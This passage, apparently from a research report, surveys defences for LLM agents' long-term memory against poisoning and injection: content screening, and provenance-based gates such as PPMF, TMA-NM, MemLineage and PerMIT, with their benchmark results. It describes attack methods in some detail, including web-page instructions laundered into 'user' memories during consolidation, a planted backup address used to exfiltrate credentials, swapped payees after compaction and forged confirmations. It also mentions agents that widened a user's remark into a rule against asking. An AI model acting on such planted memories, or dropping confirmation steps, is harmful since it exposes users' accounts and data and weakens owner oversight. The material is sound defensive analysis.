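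Screening at retrieval was less accurate. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but this removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A review of 50 dropped memories found that the text justified dropping only two. This screen checked each memory without the user's question or the original conversation, which probably made harmless fragments look suspicious. None of the screens measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the test was too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points.

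Everyday conversation contains few standing rules, so these figures probably understate how often a screen would flag legitimate memories for an assistant whose users dictate preferences and corrections. Karunanidhi ran detectors on harmless sentences that contained typical trigger words. Two flagged 42.8% of them, while the screen that had missed all the false statements flagged 3.5%. A company that discusses computer security with its agent could lose many legitimate notes if it chose the wrong detector.

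Screening still takes little effort and helps defend against content with a recognisable form, such as invisible characters, passwords and crude commands. Stored passwords were a useful signal in Karunanidhi's tests. The system caught 155 of 250 indirect injections before consulting a language model. All 155 set off the check for secrets, and none set off the rules against injection.

Screening can also push attackers towards less effective wording. If a perfect filter had stopped every open attack in MPBench, the best remaining attack on Hermes would have succeeded 36.0% of the time instead of 70.5%, and the best on OpenClaw 3.7% instead of 9.4%. Some harmful goals are hard to achieve without a command. When GhostWriter tried to make agents exceed their permissions, such as by sending email without the user's review, descriptive messages worked much less often than directive ones. The benefit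 of screening is probably smallest for agents built on the strongest models, since crude commands in emails already failed to get anything into the memory of agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Quarantining an entry worded as a standing rule is better than rejecting it, because the entry may well be a lesson worth adding to the operating instructions. The software can send it to the owner with the records behind it. The owner could then check the testing lesson, and a false alarm would take a minute of the owner's time rather than cause another failed deployment.

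## Tying a memory's authority to its source

Source-based controls limit an entry's authority, meaning what it may justify, based on where the entry came from. The software records that origin in a field that the model can't edit. Because the entry's wording doesn't affect its authority, nobody has to decide whether the text is an instruction. The company's agent could save a backup address from a web page and repeat it when asked, but it could not send login credentials to that address based on that entry alone.

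### How consolidation loses the source

The record of a memory's source has to be kept outside the memory's text because consolidation often removes the source. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that contains an instruction for agents to resume a workflow called PM-A011 when they set up a monitor. The summarising model stores this as "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". The user never mentioned the workflow, but in a later session the entry looks like one of the user's habits. Xu and colleagues call this laundering because the stored memory keeps the claim but omits its doubtful source.

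In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim, such as where the user lives. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source with no authority to settle it, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then consolidated the histories under seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta.

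In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some claims from the weaker sources as if they were the user's own facts, decisions or rules. On average, they did this with 17.8% of those claims, stored another 8.2% with their limits intact, and did not store the remaining 74.0%. So about two-thirds of the weaker claims that reached memory gained authority. When the models had to store every claim, instructions to preserve the source cut the share that gained authority from 55.8% to 9.9%.

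This loss affected what agents did later. When an entry had no source, the models took the requested action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did. Naming the source in the sentence reduced the first figure only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the entry could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, and the label and named source together reduced it to 2.7%. The agents also completed slightly more of the permitted actions. But GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the forbidden actions with only the label, which is a good reason to have software enforce labels instead of leaving the model to interpret them.

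Compaction can lose the source of information within a single session. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every one put the model's summary into the conversation as a user message. They then tested Progent, a program that works out from the user's request what the agent may do. In one scenario, the user gave their landlord's account number, the agent read a notice with a different one, and after compaction the user asked it to pay the rent. Progent permitted a payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another when it worked from the summary, and in none when it worked from the user's own messages.

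The summarising models were much better at flagging commands than data. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they mostly repeated an account number without comment when it appeared as plain data. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) adds that this risk extends to long-running agents with no memory feature, because a summariser has to process the whole context and has no way to leave the doubtful parts unsaved.

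### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

Xu and colleagues propose the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), software that labels what enters the agent's memory and decides which tool calls go ahead. Provenance means the record of where a claim came from. PPMF stores each memory as

*m* = (*c*, *s*, *τ*, *h*, *r*, *e*).

The model writes only the content, *c*. The platform uses its own logs to fill in the source *s*, the trust level *τ*, the history of changes *h*, the risk labels *r*, and a flag *e* for memories that derive from outside content. A web page therefore can't raise a memory's trust level by including the words "user-confirmed".

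The trust levels run from lowest to highest:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

When a model combines several observations into one memory, each claim *q* gets no more authority than the least trusted observation *o* that supports it:

auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }.

Under the non-amplification rule, a claim can have more authority than its sources only through an event that the platform records, such as a click on a confirmation button. Each event applies to one user, target, type of risk and scope. If the agent merges the owner's message about weekly backups with an address from a web page, the claim about the schedule keeps the owner's level of authority, while the claim about the address is still treated as external.

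Before each tool call, PPMF identifies the memories that support it. If the agent cites memories, PPMF uses those. Otherwise, it matches details such as account numbers, files and web addresses against the stored records. If the match is unclear, it treats every memory the agent retrieved as support. The call goes ahead only if the least trusted supporting memory meets the trust level the action requires.

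| Type of action | Examples | Minimum trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow or an account | User history |
| External effect | Posting, sending email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Checkout, booking, payment | User-confirmed |
| Credential change | Changing a password or secret | User-confirmed |

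This decision does not involve a language model. The "trusted tool" level covers only the tool itself, so if a trusted tool reads a web page, the tool's output counts as external.

### How well PPMF worked

In each test, a model wrote a memory from material in one session, and the agent then considered a high-risk action in a later session. The malicious cases relied on outside content, while the legitimate ones had a recorded confirmation from the user. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of legitimate actions completed. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use banking, messaging, travel and office tools. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for the first three columns, and Mistral-7B wrote them for the last.

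| Defence | Hand-built cases | Disguised cases | AgentDojo cases | Local web server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% / 100% | 93.3% / 100% | 49.0% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 100% |
| Content filter | 20.0% / 50.0% | 93.3% / 100% | 28.1% / 0% | 5.0% / 20.0% |
| Gate without source records | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PPMF | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The zeros in the last row are expected, because a rule that never lets external content authorise a payment will stop every external memory from doing so if all the labels are correct. The tests confirm that the software applies this rule, including on 629 malicious cases that Xu and colleagues derived from real agent runs. They don't measure how often labels would be correct in ordinary use. In the AgentDojo column, the agent completed only 4.2% of legitimate actions without a defence and all of them with PPMF.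 A firewall should not make an agent more capable, so the difference probably comes from the memory text, which differed between the two conditions.

The ablations, which removed parts of the system, are more informative. On the hand-built cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-3B, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time with no defence. Searching the finished summaries for signs of their source left the rate at 86.7%, because the summaries no longer contained those signs. When the model mentioned sources in the text but there was no gate, the rate was 96.7%. Without source records, the gate blocked every attack but also every legitimate action.

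One simpler version did as well as the full system in all four ablation settings. It combined source-preserving summaries with a filter that looked for their source cues. The ablations therefore support keeping the source and checking it before the agent acts, but they don't show that PPMF's gate is necessary. A forged source in the text might fool the simpler filter, though this comparison didn't test that.

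PPMF's main drawback was that it sometimes failed to find a genuine confirmation. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, it allowed 79.4% of confirmed actions when the search returned ten results and 99.0% when it returned 20. Recalling facts, continuing saved workflows and reusing preferences needed no extra confirmations in 150 test cases.

### Tracking what an entry came from

A memory can be rewritten several times, so the software also has to track which entries produced which. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each entry cryptographically and records the earlier entries that influenced it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for the strength of the influence, and a new entry takes the least trusted label among the earlier entries whose links exceed a threshold weight. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link in a chain from an untrusted entry exceeds the threshold, the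 last entry is also labeled untrusted.

The proof leaves a gap where links are weak, because MemLineage treats a new entry as trusted if no parent exceeds the threshold. A model may assign the weights, and Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the system by getting the model to score every link low. A developer can choose to distrust entries with only weak links by default, but this causes more false alarms. MemLineage stopped all the attacks in the main tests, which were scripted rather than adaptive.

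The idea of tying data's authority to its source predates language models. In 1977, Kenneth Biba described an integrity model for computer systems in which less trustworthy input can't alter more trustworthy data. CaMeL and FIDES apply a related approach, information-flow control, to agents. They track untrusted data and restrict how it can affect tool calls, but both mainly protect a single session.

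### TMA-NM

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that a memory's authority should not depend on anything an attacker can change by rewriting. Louck calls such signals malleable and identifies three ways to exploit them. The agent can paraphrase a web page into its own note, a trusted tool can repeat the attacker's text, or the attacker can plant several copies of a claim that seem to confirm each other.

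Louck's system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), gives each memory entry a fixed level of authority when it is written, based on its source. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform an answer, and outside content cannot justify any action. Anything derived from untrusted content also lacks authority, even the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. The system also keeps a log that reveals later tampering.

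Before a consequential action, TMA-NM goes through these steps:

1. Find the value that matters for security, such as the payee, the recipient or a setting.
2. Look for untrusted entries among the retrieved memories that supply this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that support the value, such as an internal supplier register and a bank's confirmation. If there are at least two, allow the action.
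4. Check for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse and ask the user to confirm.

An authorisation covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once. If an attacker swaps the payee after the user approves a payment, the authorisation no longer matches.

### What the theorems cover

Louck states three theorems about a simplified model of this process. The first is that any gate that relies on an entry's text, or on a derivation link that rewriting can break, permits an attack in which an outsider's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it. The second is that safety fails if the software doesn't permanently set each entry's origin when the entry is written. The third is that doing so, and raising authority only through two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation,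 is enough to prevent such attacks.

Louck established these results with a model checker, a program that tried every possibility in a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. For the third theorem, it checked 3,270 states. Louck then used the checker to show that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and argued by hand that this doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. A fully computer-checked proof for memories of any size remains future work.

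The third theorem is close to true by definition. In the model, paraphrasing changes only the text and the links, and the gate uses neither. The check is still useful because it could have found a sequence of steps the designer overlooked. But the check assumes every origin label is correct, which is the hardest part to achieve in real software. The second theorem also applies only within the model, so it doesn't rule out other designs, such as one where a person approves every payment.

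### The TMA-NM benchmark

Louck compared five types of defence on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The laundered attacks used the three rewriting methods. The last column shows how often the agent acted on an outside value, without asking, when the action was legitimate but no trusted source had confirmed the value.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Confirmed legitimate actions | Unconfirmed actions taken without asking |
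|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring by content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session information flow | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck tested simplified versions of the rival defences, and the assumptions in those versions explain some of the failures. The information-flow version treats all stored memory as clean, so it offers no protection once the memory is poisoned. The derivation version treats an entry as trusted when its links are inconclusive. In a separate test on three models, a stricter default stopped attacks through the agent's own summaries, but 74% of the attacks that a trusted tool repeated still worked. The stricter default also blocked every legitimate action whose links were inconclusive.

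Tuning a content detector did not solve the problem either. When Louck set a model's threshold low enough to stop every laundered attack, the model also stopped every legitimate action. At the settings that allowed all legitimate actions, at least 25.9% of attacks succeeded.

In another study, Louck removed parts of TMA-NM. Without fixed origins, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the step that lets trusted sources confirm a value, attacks still failed, but the agent completed 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. TMA-NM also worked with Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them, because the labels were in a separate record. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of runs without the defence and in none with it, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way.

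### The backup address at both gates

Suppose the agent reads a web page that gives X as the company's backup address, and it saves the note "The backup address is X." Weeks later, the owner asks the agent to sync the login credentials to the backup, and it proposes uploading them to X.

PPMF labels the note external, however the model worded it. It blocks the upload because uploads are external effects, which require a user-confirmed memory. TMA-NM treats X as the value that matters. It finds that X came from an untrusted entry and that no trusted source supports it, so it asks the owner.

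If the owner confirms the address, the result depends on how they do it.

| How the address got its support | PPMF | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved it from a web page | Blocks the upload until the owner confirms | Asks the owner |
| The owner typed it in an earlier chat | User history only, so still needs a confirmation | Allows the upload |
| The owner confirmed it through the interface | Allows uploads within the confirmation's scope | Allows this upload once |

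TMA-NM is therefore more permissive about what the owner types and stricter about repeated use of an address from the web. If the owner had typed X and the agent also retrieved the web note containing X, TMA-NM's steps, read literally, would lead it to ask again, because the web note supplies the value and the owner is only one trusted source.

Neither gate can verify that X is the right address. If an owner approves a criminal's address, the confirmation is still valid, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude tricked users from their guarantee. The confirmation request should at least name the web page the address came from.

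### Where the assumptions can fail

Both systems need correct origin labels, and a message's channel may not identify its author. An agent that labels messages by channel would give the user's authority to text from a company's "Summarize with AI" button, or to text the user pastes from an email. TMA-NM would also have treated the Telegram messages in the OpenClaw experiments as coming from the owner.

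Software can also lose a label after assigning it correctly. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an early version of the consolidation step in altk-evolve, a system that turns agents' traces into guidelines. Whenever this step merged guidelines, it rebuilt their records from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of supporting cases. The developers now test for this automatically.

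Xu and colleagues tested how PPMF handles missing and false labels. Removing the source from 20% of records let no attacks through, but PPMF then allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. Forging confirmations for 10% of records let 8.8% of attacks succeed, so the gate's failure rate was close to the rate of forgery.

An attacker can also misuse a genuine label. Fei and colleagues found that a gate that checks only whether the user wrote a message would accept an old message replayed by an attacker and miss the deletion of a later one, such as a cancellation. Their own gate therefore requires the user's complete messages in order. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. OpenAI has adopted a simpler form of source labelling. Since 15 October 2026, the Codex component that reviews risky actions has attributed compaction summaries to the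 assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues added a false payment request to a stored summary, the earlier version of this component approved 5 of 33 payments and the later version approved none.

TMA-NM also depends on its trusted sources being independent. In Louck's tests, compromising one source was not enough for an attack, but compromising two independent sources let 67% of attacks succeed. Two sources that shared a provider were just as dangerous unless the software counted them as one. A small company may have few facts that two independent systems can confirm. Its backup address, for example, is unlikely to be in any register, so the company would rely on the owner's approval, and the owner may become careless if asked often.

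The list of risky actions must also be complete. When Xu and colleagues labelled 10% of risky actions as reading, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. Even a correctly labelled action can be riskier than its label suggests. PPMF lets external content justify reading a web page, but a web request can carry private data in its address. Several low-risk actions can also combine to cause harm, and Xu and colleagues' tests don't fully cover this.

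The software must also identify which memory an action relies on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, distinguishes what influenced an action from the evidence that supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. TMA-NM reads the payee directly from the tool call, but if the agent pieces together an account number from several harmless-looking notes, the software may not connect the number to any of them. Louck lists this as an open problem.

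### Answers that stay biased

A gate on tool calls has little effect on what the agent tells its user. Louck says that TMA-NM does little to prevent biased answers, though it can show where a memory came from. A planted claim that one supplier is the most reliable could still shape the agent's advice, and the owner might then sign a contract with that supplier without the agent calling any tool. Ranking untrusted sources lower in searches can make answers more accurate, but Lin and colleagues note that it can also exclude legitimate evidence.

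*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by hiding untrusted memories from the main agent. The agent receives only a reference to each memory, while a second model with no tools searches the text. The agent can use a value only after the user, or a model acting as a checker, confirms it exactly as displayed. A computer-checked proof shows that hidden text can affect the agent only through what the confirmation screen displays. Unlike Louck's model check, the proof covers interactions of any length.

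This protection makes ordinary facts harder to use. PerMIT treats all tool output as untrusted, so the agent could not read the restart time it had found in a log until somebody confirmed it. Jiang and colleagues also point out that trust in their system means permission to use a value and doesn't guarantee that it is true.

### Whether the line between instructions and facts still matters

There is a strong case that source-based controls make it unnecessary to separate instructions from information. Zhan and colleagues built pairs in which the claim was identical and only its source determined whether the agent should act. If a gate ignores wording, an attacker gains nothing by disguising a command as a description. The developer still has to sort actions by risk, but does so from a list of tools, which an attacker can't reword.

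The refund habit exposes a weakness in this argument. The habit removes the agent's reason to ask before paying, but it doesn't supply a payee or an account number, which the agent gets from the payment service. Read literally, TMA-NM's steps let the refunds go ahead because no untrusted entry supplies the value that matters. PPMF handles this better because a payment needs confirmation regardless of any habit recorded in the agent's notes, unless the developer counts a vague request for "the usual refund pass" as confirmation. Of the two systems, only PPMF clearly prevents a learned entry from waiving a check as well as from approving a recipient.

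Knowing the source of a memory also doesn't settle what the source meant. Zhan and colleagues point out that a calendar can show that a time is free but not that the user wants to book it. Similarly, an owner who types "we usually refund late deliveries" is describing a practice and may not be authorising the next refund. A gate that lets everything the user types justify an action will miss this difference. It may also fail to catch a note that is broader than the user's words, as when agents turned a remark about small chores into a general rule against asking.

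Gates on risky tool calls don't cover an agent's tone, its priorities or its decisions to refuse a request, so a planted rule can change these without any authority. Owners therefore still have reason to keep their operating instructions in a locked file. For payments, uploads and deletions, though, the software now needs to check only who wrote an entry and whether the user has approved the action, not whether the entry sounds like a command.

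The testing lesson can stay in the agent's notes under either system. It came from the agent's own work and only adds a harmless step, so the agent can follow it without special authority. But neither gate makes the agent follow it, so the owner may still want to promote it to an operating instruction.
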